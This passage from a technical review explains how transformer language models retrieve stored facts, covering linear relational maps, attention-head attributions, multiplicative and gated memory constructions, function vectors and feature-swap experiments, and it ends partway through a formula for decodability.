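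Inverting a map's matrix $W_r$ also gives a change to the vector for "Miles Davis" that should make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. These edits succeeded most often for the relations whose maps matched the model best (a correlation of 0.84). This is evidence that the model uses the directions the maps pick out, and that these directions do not merely correlate with the answer.

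Two maps can extract two answers from the same vectors. When GPT-J processed "Bill Bradley was a", the map for sports gave basketball and the map for universities gave Princeton, both correct for the former senator. An answer can also be present in the vectors without reaching the output. The team gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model's top token was the true answer 2% of the time, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

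This is strong evidence for packing but weaker evidence about the filter. The function that Hernandez and colleagues approximated includes every later attention and feed-forward layer, so a good linear fit doesn't show that attention alone reads out the answer.

### Why some relations are hard to decode

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct explanation of the uneven results. On OLMo-3-7B, the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. The paper introduces a similar readout, the *entity lens*, built from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a name in place of the braces. The lens uses no information about any relation, but the higher it ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better that relation's own map tended to work.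 The rank correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

A relation thus seems to decode easily when its answer is among the things that the name most readily brings up, which is usually true of a footballer's sport but not of a father's name. A map can succeed by elimination when there are only a few possible answers, but it tends to fail when there are hundreds of nearly unique ones, even if the lens ranks them fairly well. Scoring only the first token also inflates the results for some relations. For 54 of 91 people, for example, the model's answer to the university question began with "University".

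Geva and colleagues' attributes rate did not predict the maps' accuracy. The correlation was −0.40 in OLMo and close to zero or negative in the other models. A vector can apparently encode many related words without making a particular answer easy to extract.

The maps are also less specific than the individual relations. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract broad properties. For instance, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both pick out something like "country of X".

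Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether a linear classifier can identify the relation being recalled just before the model produces the answer. In four Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier did best when given each attention head's contribution separately, choosing among five relations with 90% to 91% accuracy. When it had only what the heads brought from the first-named entity, accuracy fell to about 65%, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words.

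When Popovič and Färber's classifiers had to choose among sixteen relations, their F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Precision was lower for relations that have many possible answers, that tend to link entities already connected in other ways, or whose signal is spread over many heads. Popovič and Färber suggest that overlapping directions could be responsible, but their evidence is correlational. The classifiers identify relations, not answers, so the agreement with Rohweder and colleagues about relations with many possible answers is suggestive at most.

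### Answers as sums of contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, looked inside the readout and found that much of it happens by addition. They used *direct logit attribution*, which relies on the fact that a token's final score, its logit, is almost a linear function of the residual stream, so the output of each component adds a measurable amount to that score. Chughtai and colleagues took this one step further. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its effect on the score of token $t$ splits into parts

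$$\alpha_{h,k}\; u_t \cdot M_h x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $u_t$ the direction that raises the score of $t$. This separates what a head takes from the subject's tokens from what it takes from the relation's.

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, and wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each relation, they classified each attention head by how much of its contribution to the correct answer came from the subject's tokens and how much from the relation's, averaged over subjects. A *subject head* got more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's, a *relation head* was the reverse, and a *mixed head* fell in between. They acknowledge that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, particularly around mixed heads.

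| Component at the final position | What it promotes | Share of the correct answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the subject, requested or not | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many answers of the requested type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, often with the correct answer ahead | 27% |
| Feed-forward layers | Many answers of the requested type | 30% |

The shares leave out several components that lower the correct answer's score.

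Subject heads often raise the scores of attributes that are irrelevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, a subject head adds substantially to the score of "basketball". One such head, in layer 22, attends strongly to Jordan's name regardless of the question. The model still gets the country right because other contributions outweigh the irrelevant one.

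The runners-up show the same thing. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the three highest-scoring tokens were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to it but isn't a country. Italy comes first because it gains from both sources.

Adding contributions from different tokens can determine which answer scores highest even within one head. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation's tokens contributed 1.08 points to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" through a mixed head. The name added about 0.27 to "games" and 0.40 to "basketball", so "basketball" had the higher total, 1.43 to 1.35.

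Feed-forward layers at the final position behaved much like relation heads. For the sports question, they raised the scores of many sports by similar amounts regardless of the person named, and did not favour the correct one. This suggests that they narrow down the type of answer without selecting the fact. However, Chughtai and colleagues measured only direct effects on the output, so these layers may do more than the method detects.

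All four kinds of component matter, to varying degrees. On the sports prompts, removing the direct contribution of subject heads raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 17%, while removing that of feed-forward layers raised it by 483%. On the prompts asking for a landmark's country, the increases were 250% for subject heads and 207% for feed-forward layers.

Addition may also help with interference. Chughtai and colleagues found that the same heads often carry closely related facts, such as "basketball" and "NBA" or "France" and "Paris", and they doubt that a linear readout alone could separate them. A boost to all sports would favour "basketball" over "NBA" without requiring a cleaner reading of Jordan's vector.

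Rohweder and colleagues provide separate evidence for addition, from a different model and method. Their version of the linear map gives token $t$ the score

$$u_t \cdot b_r + \beta\, u_t \cdot W_r s$$

Only the second term depends on the subject. They exchanged terms between the "capital" and "largest city" relations for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full map for "capital" gave the correct capital for 12 countries. Combining the constant for "capital" with the subject term for "largest city" also gave 12 correct capitals, while the constant alone gave none. With the constant for "largest city" and the subject term for "capital", the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

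So the constant carries most of the information about which relation is meant, and the subject term is partly reusable. This looks more like a general description of the country plus a constant that favours capitals than like a separate extraction for each question. The test is mild, since the answer to both relations is a city. When the subject term came from the neutral "is known for" prompt, only 7 capitals and 4 largest cities were correct. A harder test would exchange father and mother, but the maps for those relations almost never work.

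### How far the question steers attention

Even with addition, the relation could select among answers by controlling which heads read from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues identified only a handful of such cases in Pythia-2.8b, all involving countries. For example, a head in layer 17 attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city.

In experiments on facts that change over time, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* also found that changing the relation altered which heads read the subject's vector. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads took from the subject showed that the correct prediction depended on it. The misfiring heads therefore can't be the full explanation.

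The mechanism also appears to depend on model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation's words yet promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's words to the name, the head no longer favoured the correct sport. Earlier layers had evidently copied information about the person onto the words "plays the sport of", where the head read it. In this model, then, the answer does not always move directly from the name to the final token.

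Attention can, in principle, select the correct answer and exclude the others. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model without feed-forward layers in which one head adds every attribute of the requested type and another filters out those that do not belong to the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a construction in which each layer's attention heads discard half of the remaining answers, so three layers can choose among eight relations. These results show only that such models can exist, and trained models may work differently.

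Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured directly whether components respond to the subject or to the relation. They replaced one component's output at the final token with its output from another prompt, and recorded the change in $Y$, the margin by which the correct answer beats a wrong one. Their index is

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

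An index of 0 means the swap makes no difference. In GPT-2 small, swapping in the first feed-forward layer's output from an unrelated prompt gave an index of 0.214. The index dropped to 0.081 when the other prompt had the same relation, but only to 0.172 when it had the same subject. For layer-9 attention, the index was 0.067 with an unrelated prompt and 0.014 with a prompt about the same subject, but it changed little when the prompts shared only the relation.

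The early layer can strongly affect a single answer. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first-layer output for "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from first place to 95th. Most of this influence passes through later layers. Holding the late layers at their original outputs removed 82% of the average disturbance, and late feed-forward layers accounted for much more of this reduction than late attention did. This fits the finding that feed-forward layers at the final position promote answers of the right type.

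However, calling the first layer "sensitive to the relation" may overstate what it does. At that depth, the final position contains little beyond its own word and what one round of attention has added, so the layer may be responding more to the word "by" or "in" than to ownership or location. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most sensitive early component was instead the first attention layer.

Replacing the output of layer-9 attention in GPT-2 small with its output from a different question about the same subject did almost no harm. This is what one would expect if the layer delivers much the same information about a subject whatever the question, rather than only the requested fact. But swapping this layer's output had a fairly small effect even when the subjects differed, so other layers could still be more selective.

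## Mixing context into the key before the lookup

At the final token of "Marie Curie was born in", the input to a feed-forward layer is roughly the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, so the layer key can depend on both.

Whether this allows selective recall depends on what the layer does with the sum. A purely linear memory fails even with only two people and two cities, because at some point the model has to multiply information about the subject by information about the relation.

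### Why adding the context is not enough

Suppose Ana was born in London and lives in Paris, while Ben was born in Paris and lives in London. Each person has a vector $s$, each relation has a context vector $c$, and a matrix $M$ serves as the memory. Since $M$ is linear,

$$M(s + c) = Ms + Mc$$

Changing the context from "born in" to "lives in" shifts the output by $M(c_{\text{lives}} - c_{\text{born}})$. This shift doesn't depend on $s$, so it is the same for every subject. But Ana's output has to move from London to Paris, and Ben's from Paris to London.

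No choice of vectors or weights avoids the problem. Call London's score minus Paris's score the margin. In a linear memory, the margin is a number $a$ that depends on the person plus a number $b$ that depends on the relation. The four facts require

$$a_{\text{Ana}} + b_{\text{born}} > 0, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{lives}} > 0$$

$$a_{\text{Ana}} + b_{\text{lives}} < 0, \qquad a_{\text{Ben}} + b_{\text{born}} < 0$$

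Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four numbers is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that it is negative, so at most three of the four answers can be right. With $a_{\text{Ana}} = 1$, $a_{\text{Ben}} = -1$, $b_{\text{born}} = 0$ and $b_{\text{lives}} = -2$, for example, the only wrong answer is that Ben lives in Paris.

Extra dimensions don't help. Placing $s$ and $c$ side by side in one longer vector doesn't help either, because a linear map of that vector is still the sum of one term for the person and one for the context.

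Addition works when a subject has only one answer of the requested type. Suppose the name "Marie Curie" adds one point each to "Warsaw" and "physicist", and "was born in" adds one point to every city. Warsaw then has two points, while "physicist" and "London" have one each. The summed contributions of attention heads put Italy ahead of Albania and Rome in the same way. But for Ana, London and Paris each get one point from her name and one for being a city, so they remain tied.

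Theoretical results about recall can depend on whether relations share answers. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, point out that the closest earlier analysis gave each relation its own set of possible answers, which makes irrelevant answers easier to rule out. Their analysis lets relations share answers, as when the same city can be a birthplace or a place of residence.

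### Multiplying the name by the context

Mizraji, Pomi and Lin (2018), in *Improving Neural Models of Language with Input-Output Tensor Contexts*, describe a memory that multiplies the input by its context. They propose it as a model of language in the brain, but the algebra is useful for transformers too. The memory first forms the Kronecker product $s \otimes c$, a list of every number in $s$ multiplied by every number in $c$. If both vectors have two numbers, the list is

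$$s \otimes c = (s_1c_1,\; s_1c_2,\; s_2c_1,\; s_2c_2)$$

The memory matrix stores an answer $v_{ij}$ for each subject $s_i$ in each context $c_j$:

$$M = \sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,(s_i \otimes c_j)^{\top}$$

Recall works because the dot product of two such lists splits into two factors:

$$(s_i \otimes c_j)\cdot(s_k \otimes c_l) = (s_i \cdot s_k)(c_j \cdot c_l)$$

If the subject vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the contexts, the right-hand side is 1 when both parts match and 0 otherwise. The query $s_k \otimes c_l$ then returns exactly $v_{kl}$. Mizraji and colleagues give the example of "bank", which leads to "money" in a financial context and "sand" in a geographical one.

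For the two invented people, let Ana be $(1,0)$ and Ben $(0,1)$, and let "born in" be $(1,0)$ and "lives in" $(0,1)$. Each of the four questions then has its own place in the list. If London is $(1,0)$ and Paris $(0,1)$, the memory is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for "Ana born", "Ana lives", "Ben born" and "Ben lives". Asking where Ana lives selects the second column, Paris, and asking where Ben lives selects the fourth, London.

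Overlapping vectors cause errors, but the overlaps are multiplied together when a fact differs in both person and relation, which makes its error smaller. Suppose the two people's vectors have a dot product of 0.2 and the two contexts' vectors have a dot product of 0.3. For a query about Ana's birthplace, the memory gives London 1 point from the right fact and $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ from the fact that differs in both person and relation. Paris gets 0.3 from Ana's residence and 0.2 from Ben's birthplace. London still has the higher total, 1.06 to 0.5.

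With the context held fixed, the same memory acts on the subject through an ordinary matrix,

$$M_c = \sum_{i,j} (c_j \cdot c)\, v_{ij}\, s_i^{\top}$$

so each context has its own linear map from people to places. If every context vector consists of a single 1 and zeros, as Mizraji and colleagues show, the large matrix divides into blocks that are separate memories. Attention weights that depend on the relation have a similar effect.

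Forming the whole product would be impractical for a language model. In GPT-J, the full list would contain about 16.8 million products, and a matrix converting them into one output vector would need about 69 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the entire model has. A feed-forward layer can compute only a small selection of these products.

### Conjunctions from thresholds and gates

An ordinary ReLU neuron can detect a combination even though its input is a sum. Suppose all the subject and context vectors are perpendicular and have length one. A neuron for Ana's birthplace can have the key $s_{\text{Ana}} + c_{\text{born}}$ and a threshold of 1.5:

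$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((s_{\text{Ana}} + c_{\text{born}})\cdot x - 1.5\big)$$

For "Ana was born in", the dot product is 2 and the neuron fires with strength 0.5. For "Ana lives in" or "Ben was born in" the dot product is 1, and for "Ben lives in" it is 0, so the neuron does not fire. This is a *conjunctive key*, an input pattern that matches only when the subject and a particular context are both present.

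Four such neurons, each with the right city as its value, answer all four questions. A large model would need many neurons to have one per fact, but fewer can be enough, since the residual stream carries additive votes past the layer. The additive solution above was wrong only about where Ben lives, with a margin of −3. A single neuron that fires for "Ben lives in" and adds 4 to the margin corrects the error. A model could answer most questions by addition and use conjunctive neurons only where addition fails.

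The threshold has to be higher than either part alone can reach and lower than their sum. If Ana's vector had a strength of 1.6 instead of 1, the neuron would fire on any question about her. A neuron without a threshold can also detect the combination if it has a negative weight on the competing relation. With the key $s_{\text{Ana}} - c_{\text{lives}}$, it gets an input of 1 for "Ana was born in" and zero or less for the other three questions. Either way, the neuron has to switch between on and off, because a ReLU neuron that is active for all four questions behaves linearly across them and can't resolve the conflict.

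The gates in newer models can multiply more directly. With gate weights $g$ and ordinary input weights $u$, a neuron's coefficient is often

$$m = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Leaving it out makes the algebra easier to follow. With $x = s + c$,

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = (g \cdot s)(u \cdot s) + (g \cdot c)(u \cdot c) + (g \cdot s)(u \cdot c) + (g \cdot c)(u \cdot s)$$

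Each of the first two terms depends on only the subject or only the context. Each of the last two multiplies a property of the subject by a property of the context, which gives a weighted sum of the entries in $s \otimes c$. The neuron computes this sum from two dot products, without computing all the entries individually.

One gated neuron can produce the answers to all four questions about Ana and Ben. Let $g$ be 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben, whatever the relation, and let $u$ be 1 for "born in" and −1 for "lives in", whatever the person. The neuron's value raises London's score and lowers Paris's, so a positive coefficient gives London and a negative one gives Paris.

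| Question | $g \cdot x$ | $u \cdot x$ | Plain product | With SiLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was born in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | London |
| Ana lives in | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.73 | Paris |
| Ben was born in | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.27 | Paris |
| Ben lives in | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.27 | London |

SiLU weakens the answers about Ben, but every sign is still correct.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies gated layers without the extra function. In these layers, a neuron's coefficient is a plain product, $x^{\top}(g u^{\top})x$, where the matrix $g u^{\top}$ lists how strongly each pair of input numbers interacts. Exchanging $g$ and $u$ doesn't change the coefficient, so neither is specifically "the gate". These layers reached the same language-modelling loss as ordinary gated ones for equal training time and did only marginally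 worse for equal data, so products alone can provide most of what a gated layer contributes.

Pearce and colleagues also traced a circuit in a small language model that flips the predicted sentiment of the next word after "not". The circuit has the same crossed pattern as the Ana and Ben example. If "not" only added a push towards negative words, it would make a negative prediction more negative instead of reversing it. The circuit handles sentiment rather than stored facts, but the team read its interactions from the weights of a trained layer.

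### A memory that looks up sums

A product is also a difference of two squares:

$$(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\big((g+u)\cdot x\big)^2 - \big((g-u)\cdot x\big)^2\Big]$$

Neurons that square their input can therefore combine subject and relation too. Huang and colleagues use such neurons in a feed-forward layer that receives the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector and returns the answer. They assume that all vectors are perpendicular and that each relation gives every subject a different answer.

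For each possible pair of a subject and an answer, one neuron has a key made by adding the subject's vector to the vectors of all relations that connect the two. Its value is the answer. (Two more neurons per pair let the memory recover a missing relation or a missing subject.) Asked where Ana was born, the layer computes the following:

1. The neuron for Ana and London has the key "Ana + born in". Both parts match, so the dot product is 2 and the neuron adds $2^2 = 4$ to London.
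2. The neuron for Ana and Paris has the key "Ana + lives in". Only the name matches, so the neuron adds 1 to Paris.
3. The neuron for Ben and Paris has the key "Ben + born in". Only the relation matches, so it also adds 1 to Paris.
4. The neuron for Ben and London has the key "Ben + lives in". Nothing matches, and it adds 0.

London scores 4 and Paris scores 2. Without the squaring, London would score 2 and Paris $1 + 1 = 2$, the same tie that makes a linear memory fail. The 4-to-2 result holds for any number of subjects, since each wrong answer gets one point through the name and one through the relation.

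Huang and colleagues then asked whether attention can learn to supply this memory with the right sum. Their prompts give examples of the relation without naming it, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". They froze the memory and trained the attention layer in front of it to produce the relation and then the answer.

Here addition causes another problem, because a sum doesn't record which answer belongs to which name. Take the examples "Ana → London, Ben → Paris". If attention gives all four words equal weight, their sum is the same as for "Ana → Paris, Ben → London", so the memory can't tell "born in" from "lives in". With attention weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the first name and its answer, and $w_3$ and $w_4$ on the second name and its answer, the right relation leads the swapped one by an amount proportional to

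$$(w_1 - w_3)(w_2 - w_4)$$

This difference is zero when all the weights are equal. The trained model avoids this by attending more to one example than to the other, with equal weights inside each pair. For weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the right relation scores $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the swapped one scores $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$.

Training often needed only eight example sequences to identify the relation with high accuracy. The same attention pattern emerged when the team trained the memory on facts instead of constructing it by hand. But the model has only one attention head and one feed-forward layer, and its training includes the name of the hidden relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the partly trained model can't exceed an accuracy of one third. The result proves that a layer can use sums as lookup keys and that attention can learn to provide them, but not that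 large models store facts in this form.

### Function vectors and the problem of opposites

Adding one vector can cause a large language model to perform a different task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of examples, such as words with their opposites, and found a small set of attention heads (ten in GPT-J) that carried information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many lists for the same task and summed the averages to make a *function vector*.

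They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt that contained only a new word, with no examples. This raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The tests used only words that the model handled correctly when given ten examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

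Opposites have the same crossed pattern as Ana and Ben. The opposite of "small" is "large" and the opposite of "large" is "small", while a synonym of "small" is "little" and a synonym of "large" is "big". A fixed shift that takes "small" to "large" can't also take "large" to "small". Todd and colleagues likewise note that no simple offset between word vectors can compute antonyms. If adding one vector works in both directions, later layers must combine it with the input word non-linearly.

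Two further results support this. Function vectors had much less effect when the team added them in late layers, where less of the model's computation remained. The team also tried to rebuild each vector from the 100 words it promotes most, but accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% on the country-capital task and from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms. Raising the scores of capitals as a group might be enough when each country has only one. For antonyms, the model would still have to determine which of the likely opposites is the opposite of "small".

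The contrast is only suggestive, because the country-capital result varied widely between runs, and matching the whole vocabulary instead of the top 100 words lowered it to 29.0% while raising the antonym result to 39.6%. A drop in late layers also doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward layers do the combining.

Function vectors can also be combined by addition, though this works better for some tasks than others. The team computed a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list from vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first. In GPT-J, it gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model saw ten examples. The equivalent vector for the antonym of the last item was right only 7% of the time.

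### Exchanging one part of a question

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found features that behave like function vectors in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are the units of a *transcoder*, a much wider network trained to approximate the model's feed-forward layers with only a few units active at a time. The team's transcoder had 30 million features, many of which respond to recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features seemed to produce an answer, then changed those features' contributions in Haiku itself.

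Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. In one main branch of the trace, features for "Dallas" activated features for Texas. In the other, "capital" activated features that promote names of capitals. Both groups then raised the score of "Austin", partly through features specific to that word. The trace also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

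Each branch could be weakened separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but left those promoting capitals almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features promoting capitals, with almost no change to the Texas features.

The team then replaced the Texas features with features for other places. They took the new features from similar prompts, such as one about the state containing Oakland, and added them while setting the Texas features to minus two times their normal activation.

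| Features added | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Changing one part of the internal state thus redirects the answer but leaves the request for a capital in place. The change had to be four times as strong for places that aren't US states, perhaps because they fit less well with the other active features.

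These swaps are strong evidence that Haiku represents the place and the request separately, but they don't show that it multiplies them. Additive votes would give the same answers. Sacramento is associated with California and is a capital, so it would gain from both groups, and no other city would gain from both.

The antonym experiment is closer to the harder case. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced separate features for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand (the word "small") and the language. They then swapped these parts one at a time.

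| Part exchanged | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | large | *grand* (big) | Chinese for "big" |
| Operation: antonym to synonym | little | *minuscule* (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand: small to hot | cold | *froid* (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French *grand* |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, so the operation is partly reusable. The same antonym features lead from "small" to "large" and from "hot" to "cold". Raising the scores of particular words couldn't do this unless something else selected the word that suits the operand.

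Some of that selection appears to happen in attention. The team found that the antonym features influence the answer by changing which tokens attention heads attend to, a step their method can't trace. The experiment therefore supports the idea that operation and operand combine non-linearly, but it doesn't show that they combine in a feed-forward layer. Swapping the operation also required unnaturally strong activation. The main experiment set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, and the answer changed only once they reached about four times. Swapping the operand needed only 1.5 times the normal activation.

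Addition is a more direct example of a conjunctive key. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one feature was active because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. The same feature was active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number and the journal's founding date together determine the year. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature works like an entry in an addition table.

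### How far to trust a replacement model

The traces describe an imperfect substitute for the feed-forward layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested a version built for a smaller, 18-layer model. When it replaced all of that model's feed-forward layers, the top prediction for the next word matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test included only words that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

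To study a single prompt, the team adds correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original exactly, and copies the original's attention patterns. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that two models can produce identical outputs through different mechanisms. The correction terms have no interpretation, and copying the attention patterns doesn't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another. If the relation selects an answer by steering attention, the trace omits the most important step.

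The swaps are more reliable than the traces, because Lindsey and colleagues made them in Haiku and measured its actual answers. But they are still selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and people grouped the features by hand. Changing an answer with an unusually strong push also doesn't show that the model normally takes the same path.

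Another difficulty is that conjunctive features could come from the transcoder itself. Each transcoder feature writes in a fixed direction, so the transcoder may represent one general rule as many separate features. The "6 and 9" feature could be one of a hundred pieces into which the transcoder splits a smoother calculation that the original layer performs differently.

### Letting context switch whole maps

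Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary update from Anthropic, raise this objection to transcoders and propose a different substitute. They replace a feed-forward layer with a set of linear maps, each with its own switch:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t x$$

The function $\phi$ opens map $t$ when the input matches the direction $e_t$ strongly enough to pass the threshold $b_t$. The matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ form the map. As the input changes, an ordinary neuron can change only the strength of its output, whereas an open map can also change the output's direction.

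Two maps are enough for Ana and Ben. One switches on for "born in" and sends Ana to London and Ben to Paris. The other switches on for "lives in" and sends Ana to Paris and Ben to London. This resembles Mizraji and colleagues' memory, in which each context has its own matrix, but the switches here depend on the same vector that the maps transform.

A gated feed-forward layer could contain such maps without any change to its design. If several neurons share the gate weights $g$ but have different weights $u_i$ and values $v_i$, their combined output is

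$$\sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\Big(\sum_i v_i u_i^{\top}\Big)x$$

This is a single linear map scaled by the shared gate. A group of neurons whose gates all respond to "born in" could therefore look up many people's birthplaces. The derivation shows only that the layer could work this way, and trained neurons may not share their gates so neatly.

The team trained both kinds of substitute on a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared them at the same number of active units. The smallest mixtures of maps reproduced the layer's output more accurately than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures also responded to small changes in the input more like the original layer did.

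However, equal numbers of active units don't mean equal complexity, because a single map in these experiments could act on between 32 and 512 independent directions, while a transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues note that this difference helps explain the better match to small changes. The result supports whole maps as a compact description of the layer, but it doesn't prove that the layer consists of separate maps with switches.

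It is easier to identify when a map opens than what it does. One map opened for Spanish text and another for full stops. When the team traced particular answers, some maps performed recognisable computations, but others seemed redundant. For instance, a map that opened for France connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, so its switch and its input carried much the same information. A map that opened for a relation and worked for many subjects would be more useful for selective recall.

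## A feed-forward layer as a selector over stored answers

A feed-forward layer that completes "born in" and "lives in" for thousands of people could store the facts in its weights as a lookup table, with a separate entry for "Ana, born in", "Ana, lives in" and every other pair. Or it could store no facts about Ana and only select the requested answer from an incoming vector that already holds all the answers about her. Researchers have built both designs, and in small models they can test which one training produces.

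### How many facts a table can hold

The simplest table is a single matrix, $W = \sum_i u_i e_i^{\top}$, where $e_i$ is the key of fact $i$ and $u_i$ is the direction of its answer. If the keys are perpendicular, a $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random directions the number of facts grows almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights. The facts then interfere with one another, but recall still works as long as the correct answer gets the highest score.

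*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) gives the exact limit for large matrices. With as many answers as keys, a matrix can store up to $p$ facts, where $p \ln p = d^2/2$. For $d = 1024$, that is about 48,600 facts, or 22 weights per fact. The simple sum above falls short of this limit because the scores of the correct answers vary widely, and some fall below the score of a wrong answer. The best matrix raises each correct score just above the highest score that the wrong answers are likely to reach.

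Both results assume random, unrelated keys. In a transformer, the key for "Ana was born in" is more likely to be a sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, and a linear memory fails on such sums when relations share answers. Nichani and colleagues also study a feed-forward layer, which can respond non-linearly. With enough neurons, it can approximate

$$F(x) \approx \sum_i u_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^k$$

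As in Huang and colleagues' squaring memory, the power $k$ gives full matches more weight. With perpendicular vectors of length one, the right fact contributes $2^k$ and each partial match contributes 1. For example, say Ana lives in Paris but was born in London, and she is the only person born there, while twenty other people were born in Paris. When the question is where Ana was born, Paris gets 21 points, one from each of the twenty births and one from Ana's residence. London gets only 4 points with $k = 2$, but 32 with $k = 5$.

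For the full task, Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if the number of weights in its feed-forward layer is proportional to the number of subject-relation pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Attention weights can also store the facts, and in experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could make up for fewer weights of one kind with more of the other. The proof assumes that embeddings are random and that different relations never share an answer, as with presidents and capitals. The second assumption rules out conflicts like the one between Ana and Ben.

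### Tables for uneven vectors

The vectors inside a language model are spread unevenly across directions, and some answers lie much closer together than others. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) designed a table for this case. A gated first stage maps each key to a short code for its answer, and a matrix then expands the code into a full-size output. The code's length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so the table doesn't have to store a full vector for every fact.

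The code must be longer if the answers are hard to tell apart. Dugan and colleagues measure this with the *decodability* of the answer vectors $v_i$:

$$\rho = \max_{u}\;\min_{i \neq j}\;\frac{(v_i - v_j)\cdot u_i}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert}$$

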